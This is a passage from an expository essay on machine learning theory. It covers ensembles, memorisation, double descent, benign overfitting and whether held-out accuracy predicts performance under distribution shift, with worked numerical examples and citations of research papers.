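The theory supports accepting a worse score in exchange for protection against other conditions, but a worse score doesn't guarantee that protection. Putting all eight firebreaks in the east would also do badly in ordinary years, because it would be no use against the usual sparks. The even plan works because the foresters allowed for sparks landing on either side.

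### Error as a training signal

Machine learning gives error a different role. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), a history of the concept, begins with astronomers who measured the same quantity several times and got different results. For them, an error was the gap between a measurement and the unknown true value. In the late sixteenth century, they began averaging their measurements so that the errors would partly cancel. By the nineteenth century, many scientists believed that a single law, the bell-shaped normal curve, governed errors of every kind.

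Campolo traces the modern sense of error through von Neumann's lectures to Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958. Rosenblatt credited von Neumann as one of the few people working on how imperfect networks could perform reliably. He redefined error as the difference between a network's response and the one its trainer wants. Because the trainer knows the desired response, the network can use this difference to correct itself. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams developed backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much to change each connection in a network with several layers.

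Suppose a model predicts w × x, with w = 2. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9. The derivative of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18, so increasing w reduces the error. If the training procedure subtracts 0.01 times the derivative from w, w becomes 2.18 and the prediction rises to 6.54. If the first prediction had been exactly right, the derivative would have been zero and the example would not have changed w.

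A learning system needs errors, but it uses them to reduce its error. Von Neumann's phrase about error being essential, which Campolo uses as an epigraph, could describe either a circuit that uses majority voting to work despite faulty parts or a network that learns from its mistakes through backpropagation. Only the circuit tolerates its errors, so the network's need for errors during training is no reason to leave them in a finished model.

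### Averaging wrong predictions

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging or voting. Like the astronomers' method, it lets errors cancel. An early paper, *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990), proposed combining similar networks to reduce error on new data, and made the link with unreliable machines explicit by listing "fault tolerant computing" among its keywords.

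Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, give an exact formula for how much averaging helps. Let y be the right answer, f₁ to f_K the members' predictions and f̄ their average. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus their spread. Each member's error is (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), and its square is (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y). The last term averages to zero over the members, because their differences from f̄ sum to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the formula. It also holds for weighted averages, provided the weights sum to one.

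Suppose the right answer is 10.

| Two members' predictions | Average member error | Spread | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 and 16 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The members that predict 7 and 13 are each further from the true value of 10 than those that predict 12, but their errors cancel, so their average is exactly right. Someone who chose models by their individual scores would keep the two that predict 12 and get a worse ensemble.

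The average always does at least as well as the members do on average, but it can do worse than the best member, as in the last row, where the best member was exactly right. More spread helps only if it doesn't increase the members' own errors by as much. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to create spread by training five networks on 200 examples and withholding a different 40 from each. The ensemble did no better than when every network had all 200, and in other experiments withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

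The formula also applies only to squared error. When models vote on a label, disagreement can make the result worse. Suppose three models classify five pictures as dogs or cats. All three get the first two pictures right, and each gets a different one of the other three right. Each model is right 60% of the time, but the majority vote is right only 40% of the time.

Disagreement is also useful because one can measure it without knowing the right answers. The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as the spread. If their predictions differ widely for some input, at least one of them must be far off. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label next. They repeatedly picked, out of 800 random inputs, the one on which five networks disagreed most, and the networks learned better than they did from randomly chosen examples.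 This supports using models whose errors someone can catch, but members can also agree and be wrong, like the two that predict 12.

### When overfitted members help

If an ensemble can cancel its members' errors, it may not need members that are as accurate as possible. *Learning with ensembles* (Sollich and Krogh, 1995) works this out exactly for linear models, which predict a weighted sum of their inputs. The training labels contain random noise, and a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, keeps a model from fitting that noise too closely. For a single model, the best penalty equals the variance of the noise, and a weaker one makes the model overfit.

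One case has as many training examples as inputs to the model, a noise variance of 0.2 and a penalty of only 0.05. According to their formulas, a large ensemble then does best if each member trains on a random 73% of the examples. The table gives the expected squared errors on new data, excluding the noise in the new labels, which no model can predict.

| | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| One overfitted model, trained on everything | 0.47 |
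| One overfitted model, trained on 73% of the data | 0.55 |
| Large ensemble of such models, each trained on a different 73% | 0.36 |
| One model with the best penalty, trained on everything | 0.36 |

Training each member of an ensemble on only part of the data makes that member worse but the ensemble considerably better, because the members overfit to different accidents in the data and the resulting errors partly cancel. If the regularization penalty is too strong, the members already make errors that are too similar, and withholding data only makes the ensemble worse.

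But the ensemble only matches a single model with the right penalty. It can do better when training itself is noisy, meaning that the same data produce a different model each time. Averaging then removes some of the noise, and an ensemble of ten could beat the best single model trained under the same conditions. Sollich and Krogh also found that an ensemble of ten members with very different penalties did well over a wide range of label noise, as long as its better members received more weight. Such an ensemble is useful when the amount of label noise is unknown.

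Sollich and Krogh argue for letting the members of an ensemble make more errors on new data so that the ensemble as a whole makes fewer. Their result does not support leaving some training error, because the overfitted members fit their own training data more closely than well-regularised ones would. They judge the ensemble by its expected error on data from the same source as the training data. It can cope with an unknown amount of noise in the labels, but they did not test it on inputs from a different distribution.

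### Where the analogy fails

Von Neumann's faulty parts and Ackley's comparator both involve a correct design disturbed by random faults, which learned models often lack. When Model A labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, it is computing exactly the function it learned, so there is no correct signal for a vote to restore.

Voting helps most when members make unrelated mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Models trained on the same data often learn the same shortcut. On the collages used by Teney and colleagues, every network trained in the ordinary way relied on the handwritten digit, so a vote among them would not have helped when the digit was misleading. Asking one model six times is even less promising.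 A deterministic model gives the same answer each time, like the mistaken person in Ackley's example who keeps giving the same wrong directions.

Voting can even make matters worse, because in von Neumann's formula it lowers error rates below one half but raises those above it. If three models are each wrong 60% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 65% of the time. An engineer who found a circuit that was usually wrong could reverse its output, but a learned model that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong most of the time on some rare kind of input, and its users may not know which kind.

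Combining different models can help if each adds useful information. Suppose we run Models A and B together and a person checks every picture on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 14% of the collected pictures, and only 0.5% of the labels are wrong after the person's corrections. In use, however, A is right only half the time, so the two models disagree on half the pictures, and 5% of the labels are still wrong after checking. Discarding Model A and checking a random half of B's answers would work equally well.

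## What the train-test gap does and does not show

Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of its training examples and 21% of held-out ones, while another is wrong on none of its training examples and 5% of held-out ones. The gap is one percentage point for the first model and five for the second. Anyone who equates robustness with a small gap would have to prefer the first model, even though it makes about four times as many mistakes on new data from the same source.

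The gap measures how much a model memorises. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a training example as

P(correct after training on all the examples) − P(correct after training on all the others),

where both probabilities concern the model's answer on that one example and allow for chance in the training. A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it has seen the answer. If we average over all the examples, the first term is the training accuracy. The second is the accuracy on examples the model has not seen, which is the held-out accuracy apart from the tiny effect of training on one example fewer. The average memorisation is therefore the expected train-test gap.

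So the better of the two models memorises more. Textbooks long treated memorisation as a fault, and one standard text warns that a model with zero training error will "typically generalize poorly". Several results since 2016 have changed that view.

### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 with a random one from the ten classes. Standard networks fitted these labels without any change to the training settings, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures. The table gives results without regularization.

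| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Three fully connected layers | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Three fully connected layers | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network fit 95.2% of more than a million labels chosen at random from 1,000 categories.

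This was a problem for theories that explained small gaps by the limits of what a network can fit. One measure of those limits is Rademacher complexity. To compute it, we toss a coin for each training input and find the model in the family that best matches the tosses. The complexity is the average agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A low value guarantees a small gap. But networks that can fit any labels have a value near 1, and the resulting bound allows a gap of any size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks had been limited to simple functions, they would have had high training error on the random labels.

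The small Inception network has a train-test gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Its size and training procedure are the same in both cases, so an explanation that ignores the data can't account for both gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on a network's design are usually too weak, and that useful bounds also need facts about the trained weights, the data or the training algorithm.

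Zhang and colleagues also found that regularization helped models perform well on new data but was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. On ImageNet with true labels, turning off all regularization raised training accuracy from 92.2% to 99.5% and lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%. The gap grew from 14 points to 40, so in this case a larger gap did accompany a worse model. Among models that all fit their training data perfectly, the gap equals the test error, so comparing gaps adds nothing to comparing test errors.

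### Double descent

In the textbook picture of overfitting, held-out error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. It falls while the model captures real patterns, then rises as the model starts to fit coincidences in the training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the curve to much larger models and found that the error falls a second time, a pattern it called double descent.

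In one experiment they trained a simple network on 10,000 handwritten digits. Its first layer stayed fixed at random values, and they varied the number of random features it computed. As they added features, test error followed the U, falling and then rising to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough freedom to fit every training example. At the peak it was useless as a classifier. With more features, test error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U, while training error stayed at zero. They found a similar curve for an ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, this network had 40,000 numbers to fit, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

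Their explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially only one way to fit all the examples, and that fit may need very large weights, which make its predictions vary sharply between the examples. A larger model can fit the examples perfectly in many ways. The training procedure in the digit experiment finds the fit whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), which tends to be smoother. In an illustration with ten data points, the norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

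Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians missed the second descent because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularization, which can flatten the peak. The second descent can also occur without neural networks. *Fit without fear* (2021), a review, notes that even in linear regression, a model with more parameters than examples is sometimes better than any model with fewer.

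### Must bias and variance trade off?

The U-shaped curve is usually explained by a decomposition of the expected squared error:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

If we train the same kind of model on many samples, bias is the difference between the average of the models' predictions and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. We can calculate both for the earlier example with five points, where the label was x + 1 or x − 1 and the noise was therefore 1. These figures average over all possible coin tosses, whereas the earlier ones described a single sample.

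| Model | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Degree-four polynomial | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| x + c, with only c fitted | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Recht disputes the supposed law that bias and variance must trade off, and the algebra supports his view. In the decomposition, the terms add up to the error, but one need not rise when another falls. Variance does rise with the model's flexibility in the first three rows. But the model in the last row has the same variance as the constant and none of its bias, because it fits only one number and the slope it assumes happens to be right. Double descent is another counterexample. Beyond the peak, a larger model can fit its data just as closely and yet be less sensitive to chance variation in them.

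The textbook rule still describes a common situation, in which someone makes a model more flexible when it can't yet fit all its training data. Belkin and colleagues keep the U-shaped curve as the left-hand part of their own curve, and dispute only that it is the whole curve.

### How a perfect fit can be harmless

Double descent is puzzling when labels contain noise, because a model that fits every label has also fitted the noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out exactly when fitting the noise does no harm for the minimum-norm interpolator, the linear model with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data perfectly.

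Suppose the label is x plus noise, where x and the noise both have variance 1. Each of the 100 training examples also has 10,000 irrelevant, independent inputs, each with variance 0.0001. The model can get close to the right weight for x, but to fit the labels exactly it must also fit the noise in all 100 labels, and it uses the irrelevant inputs to do this.

Suppose a training example has noise r, and let z be the list of its 10,000 weak inputs, whose squares add up to about 1. Adding r × z to the model's weights for the weak inputs changes its prediction for this example by r × (the sum of the squares), or about r, which is enough to fit the noise. A new example's weak inputs are unrelated to z, so the thousands of small contributions mostly cancel, leaving an error with a variance of about 0.0001 × r². Across all 100 training examples, the variances add up to about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01,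 so the model has memorised all the noise but almost none of it reaches new predictions.

In general, the extra error caused by noise is, up to a constant factor,

noise variance × (k/n + n/R),

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions in the data and R is the effective number of weak ones. (R is the square of the sum of the weak variances, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of weak directions if they all have the same variance.) Here k/n is 1/100 and n/R is 100/10,000, so the expected error is about 1.02, when the best possible is 1. The gap is also 1.02, because the training error is zero. If we fitted a weight for x alone, the training error would be 0.99 and the held-out error 1.01, for a gap of just 0.02. The two models are almost equally good, but one gap is about fifty times the other.

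The weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples, and their total variance must be small compared with n, or they would absorb part of the real pattern too. Bartlett and colleagues found that if the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, overfitting is harmless only when the variances shrink from one direction to the next at very particular rates. Overfitting is harmless for a much wider range of variances if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves that the effect of overfitting can be very different for Gaussian (bell-curve) and non-Gaussian data when the model minimises the sum of the absolute weights instead of their squares.

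### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that real neural networks mostly fall short of this harmless case. They classify learning methods by how the expected error on new data changes as a training set with noisy labels grows without limit.

| Overfitting | Error with unlimited data | Example of a method that fits every label |
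|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | Some averaging methods that give extreme weight to very close examples |
| Tempered | Higher than that, but better than useless | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Infinite, or no better than guessing a label | A polynomial through every point |

Copying the nearest label ends up with twice the unavoidable squared error, because the error includes the noise in both the copied label and the new one. The five-point polynomial had an error of 2 for the same reason.

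For kernel regression, which predicts from an example's similarity to the training data, Mallinar and colleagues derive the error of a perfect fit from how quickly the variances shrink in successive directions. If the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−a), with a greater than 1, the error equals the noise variance multiplied by a. One common similarity measure, the Laplace kernel, has a = (d + 1)/d for data with d dimensions, so its error is 10% above the minimum, the noise variance, in ten dimensions and 1% above in a hundred. The derivation relies on an approximation from physics, but simulations closely matched its predictions.

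The evidence for neural networks is experimental. In one experiment, a network was trained to tell animals from vehicles after some of the training labels were flipped. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and the harm persisted with more training data. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training stopped early came close to zero error despite the noisy labels, while networks trained to a perfect fit did not. All the data sets were of moderate size, so very large models might behave differently.

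Memorising noise therefore usually harms a neural network's performance on new data, though far less than textbook writers feared. The theory of benign overfitting also gives no reason to seek a perfect fit. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that wherever the theory proves a perfect fit harmless, a suitably regularised model does just as well. The model that used x alone is an example.

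### Rare cases worth memorising

Feldman's theory gives a reason to memorise. Many data sets have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data. Suppose one of 50,000 training photographs shows an unusual bird, and nothing in the others helps to identify it. If this kind of bird appears in one of every 50,000 photographs in general, memorising the label will help with future ones. If it appears in only one in 50 million, memorising the label gains almost nothing. It's impossible to tell from a single photograph which is the case, so a learner can't memorise the useful labels without memorising useless ones too.

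In the simplest version of the theory, all labels are correct. Let τ be the average frequency, in the source, of a kind that has appeared exactly once in the training data. Then

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong).

Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on those examples gets nine in ten of them wrong. This would narrow the train-test gap but add 0.47 × 0.9 × 17%, or about 7 percentage points, to the lowest possible error of about 15%.

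Some wrong labels are also worth memorising, if the learner has no better evidence about a rare kind of picture. But if a mislabelled picture is of a common kind, the learner can get the right label from other pictures of that kind, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Training with differential privacy, which strictly limits the influence of any one example, leaves a very small gap between training and test error because the model can't memorise individual labels. But Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which private training reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model without privacy. Privacy methods also add noise to training, so the lack of memorising may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

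Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared those trained on a given picture with those that were not. This gave an estimate of memorisation, since measuring it exactly would require retraining a network many times without each example in turn. For about 32% of the training pictures, training on the picture raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these pictures from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training picture clearly improved accuracy on a particular test picture, usually one that looked similar. The pairs involved 1,462 test pictures, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training picture.

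This supports the mechanism, but the measured benefit is modest. The memorised pictures improved accuracy by only 0.8 points more than random ones did, and the pairs covered 2.9% of the test set. Some of the memorised pictures were mislabelled or unrecognisable, as the theory predicts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites further support from text data but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit by combining rare features it has memorised separately.

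### When the inputs change

All these results concern new data from the same source. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, asked what happens to harmless overfitting when the inputs change but their relation to the label does not. If the variance of the strong directions is multiplied by α and that of the weak ones by β, the extra error from noise becomes roughly

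noise variance × (α × k/n + β × n/R).

If the weak inputs in the linear example become 100 times as variable when the model is in use, perhaps because of a worse sensor, the noise stored in their weights will have a much larger effect on predictions.

| Model | Train-test gap | Held-out error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| x and 10,000 weak inputs | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2.01 |
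| x and 1,000,000 weak inputs, with the same total variance | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

Held-out error is almost no help in telling the model with 10,000 weak inputs from the model with a million. The train-test gap would have been equal reason to worry about both, although changes in the weak inputs barely affect the model with a million. Spreading the noise over more directions protects a model against changes in the weak inputs but not in the strong ones.

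A shift between training and test data can also improve accuracy. Mallinar and colleagues fitted linear models perfectly to CIFAR-10 pictures sorted into two classes. Blurring the test pictures reduced the variation in weak directions and improved accuracy, while adding visual noise increased that variation and reduced accuracy. When they applied both, models trained on 500 pictures, far fewer than the 3,072 numbers that make up each picture, still did better on the altered test pictures, but with 2,000 training pictures the added noise generally made them worse.

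Neural networks followed the same pattern only when they had more inputs than training examples. With 200 examples and 2,000 inputs, the shifts that should help according to the theory did help. With 20 inputs, even those shifts increased the error, and widening the network from 512 to 2,048 units per layer did not change this. Most practical networks have more parameters but fewer inputs than training examples, so the theory's prediction that some shifts help may not apply to them.

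### Model size and stability

Another line of theory connects a network's size to its stability under small changes to the input. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for certain kinds of data, a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit them at all. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend this law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another. They define stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the model labels differently. If a classifier has p parameters and fits n noisy examples with d inputs each more closely than the best classifier could fit the source, its stability is at most about

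constant × √(p / (n × d)),

apart from a small term that matters less when d is large. With about as many parameters as examples, such a model must be unstable. High stability requires p to be on the order of n × d, which for CIFAR-10 would be about 150 million. That figure is only a rough guide. The constant is unknown, and d may really stand for the number of independent ways in which pictures vary. If that were 30, the product would be 1.5 million.

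In experiments by von Berg and colleagues, networks with at least 99% training accuracy became more stable as they became wider. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so stability increased even with train-test gaps of nearly 50 points. Size is necessary for stability under the theorem's assumptions, but von Berg and colleagues leave open whether it is enough. Their results also don't limit how much error can occur when the data come from a different source. Model A, which identifies animals by their backgrounds, could be very stable in this sense, because turning land into water requires changing a large part of the picture.

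More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect stability to a gap in robust error, meaning the error after the worst change to each input within a distance ρ. Let L be the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance. For squared error,

robust gap ≥ noise variance − (√(training error) + L × ρ)².

No model can have an expected error below the noise variance, while a smooth model that fits its training data closely must also fit slightly altered versions of them. With a noise variance of 0.25, a training error of 0.04 and L × ρ = 0.1, the robust gap is at least 0.25 − (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.16. But this gap comes from fitting noise at all, so even a benign overfitter has it. One bound on L depends on the number of examples and the geometry of the data, and involves the number of parameters only under further assumptions about the data. The link between size and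 stability is therefore less universal than the term "law of robustness" suggests.

### When a growing gap is a warning

Adversarial training is a common way to make a network withstand small input changes designed to cause errors. Each step searches for the change to each training example that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered example. More and colleagues cite a finding by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) that training this way for too long causes robust overfitting, in which error on altered training examples keeps falling while error on altered test examples rises.

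Test error can also rise during ordinary training when labels are noisy. In a simple experiment, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues trained a network on data where the right answer was always 1 but the labels had random noise added. Training and test error fell together until training error reached the level of the noise. After that, the network could reduce training error further only by fitting the noise, and test error rose.

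In both cases the gap widens as more training starts to do harm, but one can tell when that happens only by watching the held-out error. Suppose robust training error falls from 40% to 20% while robust held-out error falls from 50% to 45%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 25, but stopping when it was smaller would have meant keeping the worse network.

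## Whether lower held-out error carries over to new conditions

Held-out error is a better guide than the train-test gap to how a model will do on new data from the same source. It is harder to say whether it also predicts how a model will do on data from a different source. If models with lower held-out error nearly always have lower error after a shift too, people can use held-out error to choose between models, as long as they don't expect the chosen model to do as well in use as it did in testing. If a shift often changes the order, held-out error can lead them to choose the wrong model, as it did with Model A.

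### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that the order carries over comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many models on one dataset and measured each model's accuracy on held-out examples from that dataset and on examples from a different source. They plotted each model as a point, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the other source on the vertical axis. The models ranged from decades-old methods, such as copying the label of the nearest training example, to large neural networks.

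In most cases the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
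| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras (models first trained on ImageNet) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, regularization, training time or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10) moved it along the line but not off it.

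Miller's thesis summarises this work as a study of more than 100,000 models on 60 shifts, but the chapter that reports it lists more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations, many of them on snapshots saved during training. Snapshots of one network tend to be similar, so the number of trained models better indicates how much independent evidence this very large study provides.

### What the slope means

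The axes of the plot are not ordinary percentages. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The line is then

probit(shifted accuracy) = slope × probit(held-out accuracy) + offset.

The slope for CIFAR-10.2 was 0.77. A task with two equally common labels can illustrate what such a slope implies. Random guessing scores 50% on both tests in that task, so the offset is zero.

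| Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data | Errors on shifted data per held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 83.8% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 89.7% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 96.3% | 3.7 |

The models keep their order under the new conditions, so choosing by held-out accuracy still picks the best one. But every model does worse than its held-out score suggests, and the error rate rises by the largest factor for the best model. A hospital that needed 95% accuracy on the shifted data would need a model with 98.4% accuracy on held-out data. It could calculate that figure only if it knew the slope, and estimating the slope requires labelled data from the new conditions.

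The size of the drop is not a good basis for choosing a model either, as the pneumonia networks suggested. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) reports an exploratory comparison of models that predict deaths in intensive care. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 on data from the training period to 0.760 on later patients, while a simple statistical model's barely changed, from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas prefers the simple model for its stability, but the network was still slightly better on the later patients.

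Miller and colleagues suggest using the line as a baseline. Models trained with a method meant to improve robustness should lie above the line, meaning they do better on shifted data than ordinary models with the same held-out accuracy. This is a sensible test, but a bad model can pass it. Suppose the 99% model in the table is changed to answer at random half the time. Its held-out accuracy falls to 74.5% and its shifted accuracy to 73.2%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of only 69.4% at that held-out accuracy, so the degraded model counts as more robust.

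### Why there might be a line

In a simple theory from Miller and colleagues, the inputs with each label form a bell-shaped cloud, and each classifier's boundary is flat and passes through the midpoint between the two clouds. The probit of a classifier's accuracy is then the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, it multiplies every classifier's probit by α/γ, which is the slope of the line.

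The theory also lets the shift push the clouds in a random direction by an amount β. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever a particular classifier has learned, so the push has little effect. If σ is the original spread, then with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier's distance from the line is at most

(β / γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

With β equal to γσ and 10,000 dimensions, this is 0.027 at 95% confidence, which corresponds to less than one percentage point for a model with 84% accuracy.

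The argument assumes that the direction of the shift in the data is unrelated to what the models learned. If an adversary who knows the models chooses that direction, the linear relationship between held-out error and error under the new conditions can disappear. Shortcuts seem to violate the same assumption without an adversary, because the feature that changes is the one the model has learned to use.

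The theory also requires the shape of the clouds to stay the same, and Miller and colleagues tested this. R² was only 0.44 when they added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

Another exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test tumour detection. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. D'Amour and colleagues called this pattern underspecification.

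### Cases where the order reverses

None of these exceptions is a case where models with higher held-out accuracy have lower accuracy on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers had missed such cases because of how they chose their models.

They tested Camelyon17 again with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They made 1,000 models by retraining each network's last layer with ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. They trained another 24,000 with a penalty that encourages models to rely on different features. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital often rose with held-out accuracy up to a point, then fell as held-out accuracy kept rising.

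The ordinary models differed only slightly in held-out accuracy, so the reversal was hard to see without the more varied models. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The plot then showed a vertical band of models with similar held-out accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. A study that compares only fully trained models would therefore miss the reversal.

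Using standard training methods, Teney and colleagues found that higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, the snapshots with the highest held-out accuracy generally did not do best on the shifted test. Stopping training when held-out accuracy peaked would have sacrificed some accuracy on the shifted data.

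Choosing models by held-out accuracy can also hide evidence that doing so is a mistake. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark in which every method was tuned for held-out accuracy and scored 98% to 99%. The benchmark study reported no correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, but the held-out scores varied so little that a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

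Nobody knows how common reversals are, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. A reversal among one set of models also doesn't prove that improving accuracy on one kind of data requires losing it on another. The best methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge about the task, beat all of Teney and colleagues' models on both tests.

### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Combining wrong labels with a misleading feature can deliberately produce a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. They chose training images in which an object's region of the world helped to predict what it was, but this relation was absent from the shifted test. In some runs they also corrupted the training labels with a probability of one half.

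| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Held-out and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Rise together |
| Noisy | Perfect | One rises as the other falls |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Rise together, but less closely |

In these experiments the misleading feature was not enough to reverse the line on its own. The networks also had to memorise wrong labels.

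The explanation resembles that of benign overfitting, in which a model uses many irrelevant inputs to fit the noise in its labels. Suppose a model correctly classifies a picture as a ship by giving it a score of 10, where any positive score means "ship". The model also gives each of many irrelevant inputs a weight of 1 or −1. A shift then changes each of these inputs by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and each change lowers the score by 0.1 on average. With 50 such inputs, the score falls by 5 on average and the model is wrong about 24% of the time. With 200 it is wrong 76% of the time, and with 1,000 almost always.

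Memorising more wrong labels can make a model use more irrelevant inputs. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with linear models, a larger training set always raised held-out accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on data from a shifted distribution when some training labels were wrong.

The example depends on the shift moving most of the irrelevant inputs in the harmful direction. If half had moved the other way, their effects would have cancelled on average. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a slight tilt in the harmful direction is enough when there are many inputs. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how often real shifts have such a tilt. The label noise in the satellite experiment was also much heavier than in most carefully collected datasets.

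### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Researchers have developed many methods for training models to cope with new sources of data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared a number of them on seven collections of datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training, which minimises average training error, did as well as the best of them. Together with the straight-line relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift, this suggests that the simplest way to improve accuracy after a shift is to improve held-out accuracy.

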